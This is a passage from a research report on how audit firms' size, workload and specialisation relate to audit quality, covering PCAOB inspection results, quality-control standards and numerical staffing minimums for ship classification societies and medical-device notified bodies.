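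Reusing counterparts made a particularly large difference. Few big companies hire a small auditor, so if each of these can serve as a match only once, most Big Four clients drop out of the comparison. Reuse keeps more of them in, but makes the result depend heavily on a few companies. One set of tests on restatements included about 4,500 Big Four observations without reuse and 14,500 with it. With reuse, each counterpart served about six times. Big Four clients were 0.6 percentage points less likely to restate in the tests without reuse. Allowing reuse reduced the difference to 0.1 points and the share of combinations with a statistically significant result from 69% to 6%. *Propensity Score Matching in Accounting Research* shows that seemingly harmless choices can also greatly change the sample and the estimate in studies of other subjects.

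Matching also changes which auditors the Big Four are compared with. The companies most like Big Four clients usually employ a second-tier firm, one of the national firms just below the Big Four. Second-tier clients made up 47% of the comparison group before matching and 72% after matching with reuse, so the comparison was now largely between very large and fairly large auditors. When DeFond and his co-authors separated the two tiers, Big Four clients' abnormal accruals were lower than second-tier clients' by only 0.1% to 0.3% of assets, and the difference was usually not significant. The gap between Big Four clients and small auditors' clients was about 1.3% of assets and was significant in nearly every combination.

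Cready objected that a result that is not statistically significant may mean either that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. The matched samples in the 2011 study were often compatible with an advantage as large as the one ordinary regression had found. The two teams later debated the point in a *Comment and Response* in the same journal.

Both sides seem to be partly right. In the 2004 to 2013 data, the raw gap in abnormal accruals was 2.6% of assets, and matching reduced it to between 0.4% and 0.7%. Differences between clients therefore explain most of the gap, but not all of it. For going-concern opinions, matching widened the gap. The raw rates were almost identical, at 2.8% and 2.9%, but among comparable clients the Big Four issued these warnings about two percentage points more often.

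For a capacity standard, the comparison between tiers matters more than the average. Evidence from accruals suggests that the smallest auditors do worse than everyone else, and that very large firms do little better than large ones. But one study of going-concern opinions, which examined warnings that proved wrong and bankruptcies without a warning, found that the Big Four did better than all other firms, while second-tier firms did no better than local ones.

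### The size of the office

DeAngelo's argument applies to a firm's local offices as well as to the whole firm. *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality and Audit Pricing* quotes figures showing that Enron brought in under 2% of Arthur Andersen's national revenue from listed clients, but over 35% of the Houston office's.

Comparing offices of the same few firms removes some of the differences between firms, because offices of the same firm share a brand, training and manuals. Yu's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of big four office size on audit quality*, used 6,568 yearly observations of companies audited by 285 US offices of the Big Four between 2003 and 2005. Clients of larger offices had smaller abnormal accruals and were less likely to land just above an earnings target. Larger offices also issued more going-concern opinions. The pattern held in both the larger and smaller halves of clients,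 so big companies alone did not produce it.

Francis and Yu, who published these results in 2009, said they were not calling the work of smaller offices unacceptable. Francis, Michas and Yu (2013) studied a sample of 23,190 financial statements with 2,557 restatements, and also found fewer restatements among the clients of larger offices. Researchers have since found that larger offices in 25 European countries also issue more going-concern opinions.

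Comparing offices gives better evidence for capacity than comparing firms, because auditors in a larger office have more colleagues who have met a similar problem before. But a larger office also depends less on any one client, and the studies can't separate the effect of that independence from the effect of experience. If a regulator set a minimum headcount, only experience would improve.

### Workload

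Most US companies end their financial year in December, so their auditors do much of the work in the first months of the new year. In *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, López and Peters (2012) found that when more of an auditor's work fell in the same period, its clients had larger abnormal accruals and more often just reached an earnings target. But companies choose their own year-end, and those that choose December may differ in other ways.

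In *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019), more than 700 auditors gave the number of weekly hours beyond which they thought their work suffered. On average they were working about five hours a week more than that, and often 20 more at the peak of the busy season. Many blamed deadlines and staff shortages. They said overwork led to shortcuts and less sceptical judgement, and made it harder to keep experienced people, which would presumably worsen the shortage.

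Tired auditors are well placed to notice that they are cutting corners, but they also have an obvious interest in saying that long hours harm their work. The survey measured their opinions and did not check them against the quality of particular audits.

The number of clients per partner would be easier for a regulator to limit than hours. *Auditor-in-Charge Characteristics and Going-concern Reporting* (Sundgren and Svanström, 2014) examined Swedish companies that went bankrupt. The more audits the auditor in charge had, the less likely the last report before bankruptcy was to contain a going-concern warning. One advantage of this measure over abnormal accruals is that the companies really did fail. However, auditors who rarely issue warnings might attract more clients, so leniency could be the cause of the higher workload.

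In *What is the Relationship Between Audit Partner Busyness and Audit Quality?*, Goodwin and Wu (2016) used Australian data and found no dependable link between the two in normal conditions. They argued that partners and firms adjust client numbers to what each partner can manage, so a partner with 20 clients may be more efficient, or have simpler clients, than one with five. This argument makes more sense where partners can turn work away than at a firm like Marcum, whose client numbers grew faster than its number of partners.

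US inspectors have mostly described workload in words rather than numbers. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) stressed that reviewers need enough time to review audit work. It also reported that some firms had responded to bad inspection results by taking on fewer engagements, while others had increased training and supervision. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) attributed better results at the larger firms to more in-person work, more training for junior staff, closer supervision and more experts at head office. Several of these changes add to a firm's capacity, but firms made them at about the same time, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

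### Specialisation

Researchers rarely know how well an auditor understands an industry, so they usually call a firm a specialist if it has a large share of that industry's audits. In *National and Office‐Specific Measures of Auditor Industry Expertise*, Reichelt and Wang (2010) used two such definitions, a lead of more than ten percentage points over the nearest rival and a market share above 30%, and applied them both nationally and in individual cities. Clients whose auditor was a specialist at both levels had the lowest abnormal accruals, and these auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions.

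Minutti-Meza (2013) thought that this result might come from the clients. A firm that audits the biggest companies in an industry has a large market share there, and big companies have lower abnormal accruals whoever audits them. In his sample of 75,188 yearly observations from 1988 to 2008, national specialists' clients were more than twice as large as the others. Their abnormal accruals were lower by about 2% of assets before any adjustment, and ordinary regression reduced the difference to between 0.26% and 0.37%. He then matched each specialist's client with the company whose share price had moved most similarly, among those in the same industry and no more than 50% different in size, and found no significant difference.

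He also randomly assigned real companies to five imaginary auditors and labelled those with the largest market shares as specialists. The imaginary auditors could not have affected the accounts, but the "specialists" still seemed to do better audits because chance had given them the larger clients.

He also studied Arthur Andersen's clients, which had to find new auditors when the firm collapsed in 2002. Some moved to an auditor with a different degree of specialisation, but he found no significant change in their accruals or in signs of manipulated revenue.

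Minutti-Meza stressed that his results do not make industry knowledge unimportant. He cites experiments in which auditors who knew an industry detected errors more accurately and judged risks better. But a firm can acquire this knowledge without a large market share, for instance by hiring people from the industry or auditing its private companies, so market share is a poor measure of it. Audousset-Coulier, Jeny-Cazavan and Jiang (2013) compared 35 measures of specialisation on US-listed companies and found that different measures classified different auditors as specialists. If a regulator required a specialist, its choice of measure would therefore affect which firms qualified.

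Knowledge may also belong to individuals more than to firms. *Revisiting the effects of industry expertise on audit pricing* found that clients pay extra for a partner's experience in their industry, but not for an office's reputation in it once the partner is accounted for. Fees show what clients value, which may not be audit quality, but the finding fits the study of Big Four partners that linked a partner's specialisation to fewer restatements in difficult audits.

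Few studies cover experts from outside accounting, although complex audits depend on them. One study of US Big Four offices from 2009 to 2014 found fewer restatements and smaller abnormal accruals in offices where a larger share of staff were not certified accountants. The researchers could not see exactly what these staff did, so the result is only weak evidence that valuation or technology experts improve an audit.

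### What inspections have found since 2022

PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which researchers almost never see. The inspectors' main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct. For the Big Four, this share rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, stayed there in 2023, and has since fallen sharply.

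The latest figures, published in August 2026, cover only the six largest firms and come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The other figures come from PCAOB staff updates, and those for 2024 are partly estimates. "Unaffiliated" firms are those outside the large global networks.

| Class of auditor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
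| Big Four, US firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton, US firm | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Unaffiliated US firms with over 100 listed clients | 53% | 52% | – |
| Unaffiliated US firms with 100 or fewer | 65% | 56% | – |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 26% | – |
| Unaffiliated foreign firms | 81% | 76% | – |
| All inspected audits | 46% | 39% | – |

In inspections, the Big Four do much better than both the smaller firms and the second tier, BDO and Grant Thornton, whereas the matched comparison of accruals found little difference between the Big Four and the second tier. The two measures can differ because an auditor can gather too little evidence about accounts that happen to be right. Size is also a poor guide to how well an individual firm does. In 2023 inspectors found deficiency rates from 7% to 100% among the eight unaffiliated firms with over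 100 listed clients, and the best of them did better than any of the Big Four that year.

These percentages don't show how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits for their risk and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to study particular topics. Within each audit, inspectors mostly examine the difficult parts.

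Inspecting mostly risky audits can make a firm's deficiency rate look much higher than it is. Suppose that 10% of a firm's audits are risky, and that half of these are deficient, compared with 5% of the rest. Overall, 9.5% of the firm's audits are deficient. If inspectors choose 48 risky audits and 16 at random, they should expect about 40% of those 64 audits to be deficient.

In practice the distortion may be smaller. Among audits that inspectors chose at random, the rate of serious deficiencies was 19% in 2021, 26% in 2022 and 39% in 2023. The 2023 rate for all inspected audits was 46%. But differences in clients and in which firms are inspected still complicate comparisons between classes of firm. The PCAOB inspects firms with over 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years, so the sample of small firms keeps changing. In 2023, about 96% of the audits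 inspected at small unaffiliated firms that were new to inspection had serious deficiencies. Those firms may have lacked staff or never learned what the inspectors expect.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the Big Four's results improved because their audits got better or because the regulator became more lenient. It puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Had the earlier trend continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB published no analysis of the improvement, although it had published one the year before. Because firms can challenge draft findings in private, outsiders cannot tell whether the board removed any.

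EY, whose rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. That may well explain part of the fall, and the Big Four had begun to improve before the changes at the PCAOB. In other countries, results have worsened. According to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, regulators' inspections of firms in the six largest global networks found problems in 26% of audits in 2022 and 35% in 2025. The American improvement up to 2024 is easier to trust than the much larger one that followed. The Big Four were already enormous in 2022, so their size doesn't explain the rise or the fall.

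Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports much worse results for audits of brokers. Inspectors found fault with 66% of them in 2025, down from over 75% in 2024. Accounting Today reported that the improvement came mostly from auditors with many broker clients. Practice could explain this, though those auditors are also the largest firms.

### Is there a threshold that a rule could use?

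Size is the best supported of the three factors. Studies using different measures and periods find that very small auditors and small offices do worse work on average, even after controlling for differences between their clients. There is less evidence on workload, but the survey, the Swedish bankruptcies and the busy-season results all suggest that busier auditors do worse work, and a firm can change its workload within a year. Specialisation has the weakest support when researchers measure it by market share. Experiments and studies of individual partners provide better evidence that the knowledge of the people on the team matters.

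None of these studies provides a number that a regulator could write into a rule. The category of "small auditors" includes firms of very different sizes, and nobody has shown that quality jumps at 20 staff or at 50. Researchers use a 30% market share to define a specialist auditor only by convention. Persellin and colleagues came closest by asking auditors for a limit on weekly hours, but the answers were personal opinions, and the right limit probably depends on the person and the work.

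A cap on audits per partner would also be a guess. No study shows that quality drops at a particular number, such as 30 audits a year, and one audit of a bank can take more work than 30 audits of shell companies. A regulator could use the evidence to justify investigating a partner who signs 100 audits a year, or a three-person firm that audits a multinational. In less extreme cases, the evidence doesn't show at what point an auditor has too few people.

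## What do financial audit rules require of a firm's people and resources?

The main rules for financial auditors require a firm to have enough suitable people for each audit, but they let the firm judge how many that is and set no minimum number of staff or hours. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes these rules for audits of US-listed companies. Most other countries use or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

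ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard on how a firm manages quality, has applied since December 2022. Its American counterpart, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than planned, because the PCAOB postponed it to give firms more time. QC 1000 replaces standards that the accounting profession wrote decades ago and the PCAOB adopted in 2003 as a stopgap, according to the SEC's approval order in the Federal Register (2024). The PCAOB (2026) relaxed several requirements in September, and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

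ISQM 1 and QC 1000 both set objectives, such as assigning competent people to the work. Each firm must then identify what could stop it from meeting those objectives and design its own responses. For example, a firm whose client list has doubled might decide that overworked partners are a risk, and require head office to approve any partner's twentieth client. Neither standard sets this threshold, but once the firm adopts it, an inspector can check whether the firm followed it.

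### Accepting a client and choosing a team

A firm's duties begin before it starts an audit. ISQM 1 requires the decision to accept or keep a client to reflect the firm's ability to do the audit properly, and its guidance lists the availability of people as one factor. The firm must also keep its financial priorities from distorting the decision. The older US standard required firms to accept only work that they could reasonably expect to complete with professional competence. Regulators faulted both Marcum and Prager Metis for how they accepted clients, so the rules already covered their conduct.

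Once the firm has accepted a client, ISQM 1 requires it to assign a team with appropriate competence and sufficient time. Under ISA 220 (Revised), the IAASB's standard on quality in a single audit, the engagement partner (the auditor in charge) must also determine that the team has "sufficient and appropriate resources". If it doesn't, the partner must take action, which includes asking the firm for more. The firm's budget does not override this duty, according to the guidance. But the partner has to ask the people who set the budget and often the partner's pay as well.

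US standards require the auditor to assign important parts of the work to people whose knowledge and skill match the risk of a material error there. For example, a trainee might check a shell company's cash balance but shouldn't lead the work on a bank's derivatives.

### Bringing in specialists

An audit team can use experts for knowledge it lacks. ISA 620, the IAASB's standard on outside expertise, requires the auditor to consider using an expert when gathering enough evidence requires knowledge of another field. The auditor must then evaluate whether the expert has the necessary competence, capabilities and objectivity. The PCAOB's AS 1210 sets similar duties for auditors who hire outside specialists. They must assess the specialist's professional qualifications, experience in the type of work, reputation and any ties to the client.

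If an auditor hires a mathematician to test a bank's pricing model, both standards require the auditor to evaluate the mathematician's methods, assumptions and data before relying on the result. ISA 620 also requires the auditor to understand the field well enough to define the task and judge whether the work is adequate. The auditor remains solely responsible for its opinion, even when it relies on the mathematician's work.

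This arrangement works well when the auditor knows roughly what a good answer looks like, as most auditors do with property valuations or pensions. It works less well in a new field, where the auditor may be unable to tell a strong specialist from a weak one. Neither standard specifies how much understanding is enough. AS 1210 doesn't cover experts in information technology, because the PCAOB regards information technology as a specialised area of auditing. The auditor has to supervise these experts like other members of the team.

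### Supervising the work and checking the firm

Under the PCAOB's AS 1201, the amount of supervision required depends on the client's size and complexity, the task, the risk of error and the ability of the person doing the work. ISA 220 requires the partner to be sufficiently and appropriately involved throughout the audit, and to confirm this before signing the report. Neither standard sets a number of hours. The partner at BF Borgers with 147 audits couldn't have met this test, but a partner with 25 might, depending on the clients.

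The firm must also monitor itself. ISQM 1 requires it to inspect at least one finished audit by each engagement partner, on a cycle it chooses, and to investigate the causes of any deficiencies it finds. If the cause is overwork, the firm must fix the overwork as well as the audit file. It must also evaluate its whole quality system at least once a year. QC 1000 also requires the firm to report to the PCAOB every year. According to the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), the people who run the system must have the "experience, competence, authority, and time" for their roles.

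QC 1000 originally would have required firms to fill each main role with one person from inside the firm. The September amendments let firms divide a role or give it to an outsider. This helps small firms that have no suitable person of their own, and international networks that want one expert to cover several countries. It may also make it harder to tell who was responsible when something goes wrong.

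### How an inspector turns "sufficient" into a finding

An inspector can rarely prove directly that a team was too small, and usually starts with the evidence the team gathered. Under PCAOB standards, evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it and appropriate if relevant and reliable. The auditor needs more evidence where the risk of error is higher. The working papers must also let an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement understand what the team did, and a spoken explanation alone can't replace a missing record.

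Suppose an auditor rates a retailer's revenue as high-risk, then checks ten of its 40,000 invoices and does no other work on revenue. The inspector only has to show that ten invoices could not support the auditor's conclusion, given the risk the auditor recorded, and doesn't have to say how many would have been enough. The inspector raises this with the firm, and if the firm has no good answer, the PCAOB reports that the auditor signed without enough evidence.

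To conclude that a firm lacked capacity, inspectors need to look for a pattern across several audits and ask what caused it. They can compare partners' hours and client numbers, and check how the firm decided to accept the work. This finding is easiest to make when a firm had no proper process for checking its capacity, as was the case at BF Borgers. If BF Borgers had filled in a form every year concluding that it had enough people, inspectors would have had to argue that the conclusion was unreasonable. They would have won that argument easily, but it would be harder to win against most firms, whose capacity is less clearly inadequate.

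### The few numbers in the rules

Size thresholds in US rules mostly add duties for larger firms. A firm with more than 100 listed clients is inspected every year. QC 1000 also requires it to use an automated system to track investments that could compromise its independence, and to monitor some audits while they are under way. A firm with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners may be exempt from replacing the lead partner on an audit every five years, since it might have nobody to take over. None of these thresholds bars a firm from auditing because it is too small.

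The most disputed threshold in QC 1000 was for outside oversight. Firms with more than 100 listed clients would have had to appoint at least one person with no business or family ties to the firm to evaluate the main judgements in the firm's yearly assessment of its quality system. Firms told the PCAOB that qualified people were hard to find and that the costs outweighed the benefits. One group warned that mid-sized firms with close to 100 listed clients might avoid growing.

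The PCAOB considered raising the threshold for the requirement to 500 clients. That would have covered only five firms, according to the journalist Soyoung Ho in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, but those firms audit about 98% of the US stock market by value. The board instead dropped the requirement before it took effect. PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis argued that a reviewer whom the firm chose, paid and could remove would not reliably resist its commercial interests. His argument is a good reason to doubt the rule as written, but it could equally justify a stronger rule. Another board member, George Botic, voted for the amendments but doubted that cost was a serious obstacle for the five largest firms.

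In Britain, an independence rule in effect sets a minimum size for audit firms. Under the FRC's ethical standard, a firm may not audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its fee income. For most other clients the limit is 15%, so a private company paying £500,000 a year needs an auditor with income of at least £3.3 million. Together, the GFG companies provided King & King with two to three times the permitted share, but they were separate companies. In 2024 the FRC tightened the rule for companies under the same controlling owner.

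### The staffing figures that firms never had to publish

The PCAOB has also tried to make firms publish figures about their resources, without setting a minimum. In November 2024 it adopted rules on firm and engagement metrics for firms that audit at least one accelerated filer, the SEC's term for larger listed companies. The rules covered eight areas, six of them for both the whole firm and each audit of an accelerated filer (PCAOB, 2024).

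| Area | What firms would have published |
|---|---|
| Partner and manager involvement | Senior people's hours relative to those of junior staff |
| Workload | Average weekly hours of partners and managers, by quarter |
| Training | Average training hours per person per year |
| Experience | Average years that senior people had worked at accounting firms |
| Industry experience | Average years that senior people had worked in the client's industry |
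| Timing | Share of audit hours worked before and after the client's year-end |
| Retention (firm only) | How many senior people stayed |
| Restatements (firm only) | Corrections over three years to accounts the firm had audited |

The workload figure was the hours worked in a quarter divided by the number of weeks. A partner who worked 780 hours in 13 weeks would have reported 60 hours a week. The hours included work for other clients, training and administration, to show how busy the partner was overall. The PCAOB didn't say how many hours were too many, but it expected readers to look for outliers, such as a team working much longer hours than the firm's average.

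One commenter pointed out that a firm could raise its reported average experience by having veteran partners help briefly. If one partner with 8 years' experience spent 400 hours assisting the lead partner and another with 30 years' experience spent 10, the firm would report an average of 19 years, because ten hours were enough to count. Weighted by hours, the average would be 8.5. The PCAOB also dropped a proposed metric on the use of specialists, and the hours of outside specialists didn't count towards the total, so a reader could not have told whether a difficult audit had the technical experts it needed.

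The metrics would also not have covered much of the work in the worst capacity failures. Under the SEC's definition at the time, a company with revenue below $100 million and publicly held shares worth less than $700 million was generally not an accelerated filer, so the metrics left out most SPACs and probably most of BF Borgers's clients. The workload metric counted hours, not clients, so a partner who had dozens of audits and spent little time on each could have reported a normal working week.

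Investor groups supported the rules. CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, argued that auditors who don't want clients to choose them on price must give investors something else to judge them by. Audit firms were the main opponents. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which speaks for auditors of US public companies, urged the SEC to reject the rules. It argued that readers would misinterpret the figures for individual audits, that collecting them would take resources away from auditing, and that lawyers would use them in lawsuits. The PCAOB accepted the last point but thought the threat of lawsuits would mostly encourage better work.

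The Center also questioned whether anyone needed the figures. In its survey of 250 audit committee members, 59% said they already had all the information they needed to oversee their auditor, and 36% said they had most of it. The PCAOB noted that 27% still wanted to know more. But committee members can question the auditor in person, so their answers are weak evidence of what shareholders need. On shareholders' needs, the Center cited an investment analyst who doubted that index funds would use the figures.

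The Center for Audit Quality argued that the PCAOB could not legally demand a partner's weekly hours. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, lists information that audit firms must provide, such as their fees and the names of their clients, and the Center said weekly hours were too different from anything on that list. According to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025), the AICPA warned that the rules could drive small and medium-sized firms out of public company audits.

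The PCAOB withdrew the rules before an SEC vote or a court could settle these arguments. It had adopted them two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and they needed approval from an SEC whose leadership was about to change. The withdrawal came on 11 February 2025, a month before the SEC's deadline for a decision, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reported that the board wanted to work on versions the new SEC would accept. But Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the PCAOB, told Soyoung Ho (2025), for *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*, that the disclosures were "almost certainly dead".

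QC 1000 keeps a small part of the idea by requiring any firm that publishes such figures to make sure they are accurate and explain how it calculated them. Firms can still choose whether to publish them and which ones to include.

### A second licence for important clients

Since December 2022, a British firm has needed two registrations to audit a public interest entity, a category that covers banks, insurers, and companies with shares or bonds on a main UK market. The ordinary registration comes from a professional body such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. The second comes from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), and the individual auditors who sign the reports need it too. The FRC can refuse, suspend or remove the second registration, or attach conditions to it, so it can restrict a weak firm without waiting for a disciplinary case to end, which can take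 years.

The FRC sets no minimum headcount for registration. It judges whether the firm and its people are fit to audit public interest entities, so the test is as open-ended as the one in ISQM 1. But an outside body applies it, and can do so before the firm takes on its first such client. The register wouldn't have stopped King & King, because a privately owned steel company isn't normally a public interest entity, however large it is.

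### Judgement or numbers?

Words like "sufficient" suit financial auditing because clients range from shell companies to global banks. A single minimum team size would either be too low to matter for bank audits or shut small firms out of work they can do well. Open wording also still applies when clients start to use new technology, and it leaves firms no fixed target to meet on paper.

The main weakness of a standard based on judgment is that the firm judges itself first, as Prager Metis did with FTX. The regulator may not look at that decision for years, and then has to prove it was unreasonable. If the standard is a number, a regulator can check it in advance, and the firm can't argue that its partners are unusually efficient. For extreme cases such as BF Borgers, this advantage probably outweighs the risk of setting the number slightly wrong.

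The British register may be a better model for ordinary cases, since it shows that a regulator can check a firm's judgement in advance as well as its numbers. But to do this, the regulator needs officials who understand the work well enough to tell a capable firm from a weak one, and it has to hire them from the same pool as audit firms.

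## Which fields have set numerical minimums for auditors, and what happened?

The rules for financial auditors contain few numbers, but some other fields have set numerical minimums. The European Union (EU) used to require the firms that inspect ships to be a minimum size, and it still requires the people who assess medical devices to have a minimum number of years' experience. Certifiers of management systems use tables that set the number of audit days based on a client's headcount. US aviation rules set no minimum number for the government engineers who oversaw Boeing, and by the time of the 737 MAX there were very few of them for the amount of work.

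### Ships: a minimum size for the firm

Classification societies are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against those rules. Many governments also let them issue the safety certificates that international conventions require. The shipowner pays for both, much as a company pays its own auditor. According to the European Maritime Safety Agency's page *Classification societies*, there are more than 50 societies worldwide, of which the EU recognises 11. An EU country may authorise only a recognised society to act for it.

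In 1994, EU ministers thought that many societies lacked the structure and experience to do this work reliably. *Council Directive 94/57/EC* required a society to have at least 1,000 ocean-going ships in its class, with a combined size of at least 5 million gross register tons (a measure of internal volume), and at least 100 exclusive surveyors, who worked for no other employer. These minimums work out to one surveyor for every ten ships.

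A government could request a three-year recognition for a small society that missed the threshold but met all the other criteria, though the recognition applied only in that country. The EU didn't consider size when deciding whether to extend it. According to EU Monitor, later amendments made a good safety record a condition for both "big" and "small" societies.

The threshold did not prevent the two tanker disasters that shaped later EU law. The Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999 and the Prestige off Spain in 2002. Their classification societies, RINA of Italy and the American Bureau of Shipping, were both big enough for full recognition. French courts later convicted RINA over the Erika's pollution, and US courts rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping.

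The European Commission proposed dropping the threshold in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005). It argued that limited recognition made it harder for small societies to renew their fleets and improve, presumably because owners of new ships want a society that can certify them under any European flag. It also argued that the system made little sense if several countries each granted the same small society limited recognition. The Commission wanted recognition to depend "solely on quality and performance".

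The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) dropped all three figures. It now requires staff "commensurate with the size of the fleet", its composition, and the society's role in building and converting ships. It also kept a rule that a society may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue, so it still addresses the problem the FRC found at King & King. The European Union can also limit recognition to certain types or sizes of ship, based on what the society has shown it can do. A large society with no experience of gas tankers could therefore lose the right to certify them, which was not possible under the old threshold.

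This approach needs a regulator that visits the societies. EMSA's *Chronological list of inspections of Recognised Organisations* (2026) includes visits to the Dubai offices of DNV and Bureau Veritas in November 2025 and to the American Bureau of Shipping's Shanghai office in March 2026. The final report on the Shanghai visit took four months.

The EU can also use evidence about results. Port inspectors in Europe and the North Atlantic detain ships that are unsafe to sail, and record when they hold the classification society responsible. According to the current performance list from the Paris MoU (2026), the agreement under which these ports cooperate, inspectors held DNV responsible for 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections, or 0.14%. The much smaller Polish Register of Shipping had three in 559, or 0.54%. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, a Japanese society with 8,908 inspections, had a rate of 0.47%,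 so a large fleet doesn't guarantee a low rate.

Outcome figures are least informative for the smallest societies. The Russian Maritime Register had no detentions in 146 inspections, but a society with the Polish rate would have about a 46% chance of a clean record over that many inspections. A minimum size ensures that each society has enough ships for its record to be informative, an advantage the Commission did not discuss. AI auditors don't yet have a comparable record at any size.

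### Medical devices: minimum experience for the individual

Before a manufacturer can sell a pacemaker or a hip implant in the EU, a notified body has to assess it. Notified bodies are private organisations that EU countries designate to check products against EU law. The EU AI Act uses them too. In 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. The scandal added to pressure for stricter rules.

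The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), or MDR, sets its numerical minimums for individuals. A product reviewer, who examines a device's technical file, needs a relevant degree and four years' professional experience with healthcare products or in a related activity. Two of those years must involve the design, manufacture, testing or use of the device or technology under review, or the scientific question being assessed. Four years of testing hip implants alone would not qualify someone to review pacemaker software. A site auditor, who visits the manufacturer, also needs four years' experience, including two in quality management.

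The MDR sets no minimum headcount. It requires a notified body to have "sufficient numbers" of qualified people permanently available and enough in-house expertise to judge the work of outside experts. In exceptional circumstances, the notified body may authorise someone who can't fully show that they meet the criteria, but it must justify this to its national authority.

These rules limit who can do the work. People usually gain two years' experience with a device by working for a company that makes it, and the MDR bars them from assessing a former employer's products for three years. The independence rule is sensible, but in a specialised field with only a few manufacturers it may exclude many people who meet the experience rule.

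In the early 2010s the EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices. Their number fell as authorities inspected them more strictly, and any that wanted to continue under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) had to reapply. Only about 20 had been designated when the MDR took effect in May 2021. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), there were 51 by December 2025, plus 19 for laboratory tests, which have a separate regulation.

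Factors other than the four-year experience rule contributed to the decline. The European Commission also cites a slow and fragmented process for approving notified bodies. Manufacturers had to supply more clinical evidence at the same time, and many weren't ready. No one has separated the effect of the rule from the effects of these other factors.

The EU responded to the shortage by postponing its deadlines. Devices certified under the old rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if they meet certain conditions. Without the extension, hospitals might have lost devices they needed. But the extension also means some products have gone years longer without the stricter assessment the new rules were supposed to bring.

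By the end of 2025, members of Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, had received 25,978 applications under the MDR and issued 13,953 certificates, according to *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR*. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) put the average time to a new certificate at 13 to 18 months in 48% of cases. Notified bodies spend much of that time waiting for manufacturers, who accounted for 58% of the time in *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, with data from February 2025. In the same survey, the most common reason for rejecting an application was that it was incomplete.

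The shortage then partly turned into a surplus. Going by Team-NB's running totals, its members received about 7,300 new applications in 2024 but only 4,100 in 2025. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that notified bodies cut their own assessment staff by 8% and subcontractors by 21%. Team-NB warned that training new staff takes 12 to 18 months, so notified bodies can't quickly rebuild their teams if applications pick up before the 2027 and 2028 deadlines. A rule requiring experience makes this worse, because notified bodies can't meet a sudden rise in demand by hiring graduates.

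The Commission's reform proposal of December 2025 would reduce notified bodies' work. For most low- and medium-risk devices, they would check fewer technical files. Where there are no safety concerns, they could visit a manufacturer every two years instead of every year, and they could replace some visits with remote audits. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would also loosen the rule that certain senior people must be employees of the notified body, but leave the four-year requirements unchanged.

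The EU has also set time limits for notified bodies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), a notified body has at most:

- 30 days to review an application and sign a contract
- 120 days to audit the manufacturer's quality system
- 90 days to check a product
- 20 days to decide and issue the certificate

The quality audit and the product check can often run in parallel, so the total could be as low as 170 days. But the notified body may pause the time limit up to four times in each of these two phases while the manufacturer answers questions. The limits apply from 25 February 2027, according to NSF's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977*.

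A maximum review time can speed up a notified body that has enough staff but lets files sit. A notified body that is short of staff has to turn work away, hire more people or review less closely, and less careful review is the hardest for an outsider to notice. The Commission did guard against another problem by prohibiting notified bodies from refusing a certificate merely because time has run out.

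The Commission's evaluation found that the MDR is beginning to make devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. The evaluation covered the whole regulation, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer with four years' experience catches more faults than one with two.

### Management systems: a minimum length for the audit

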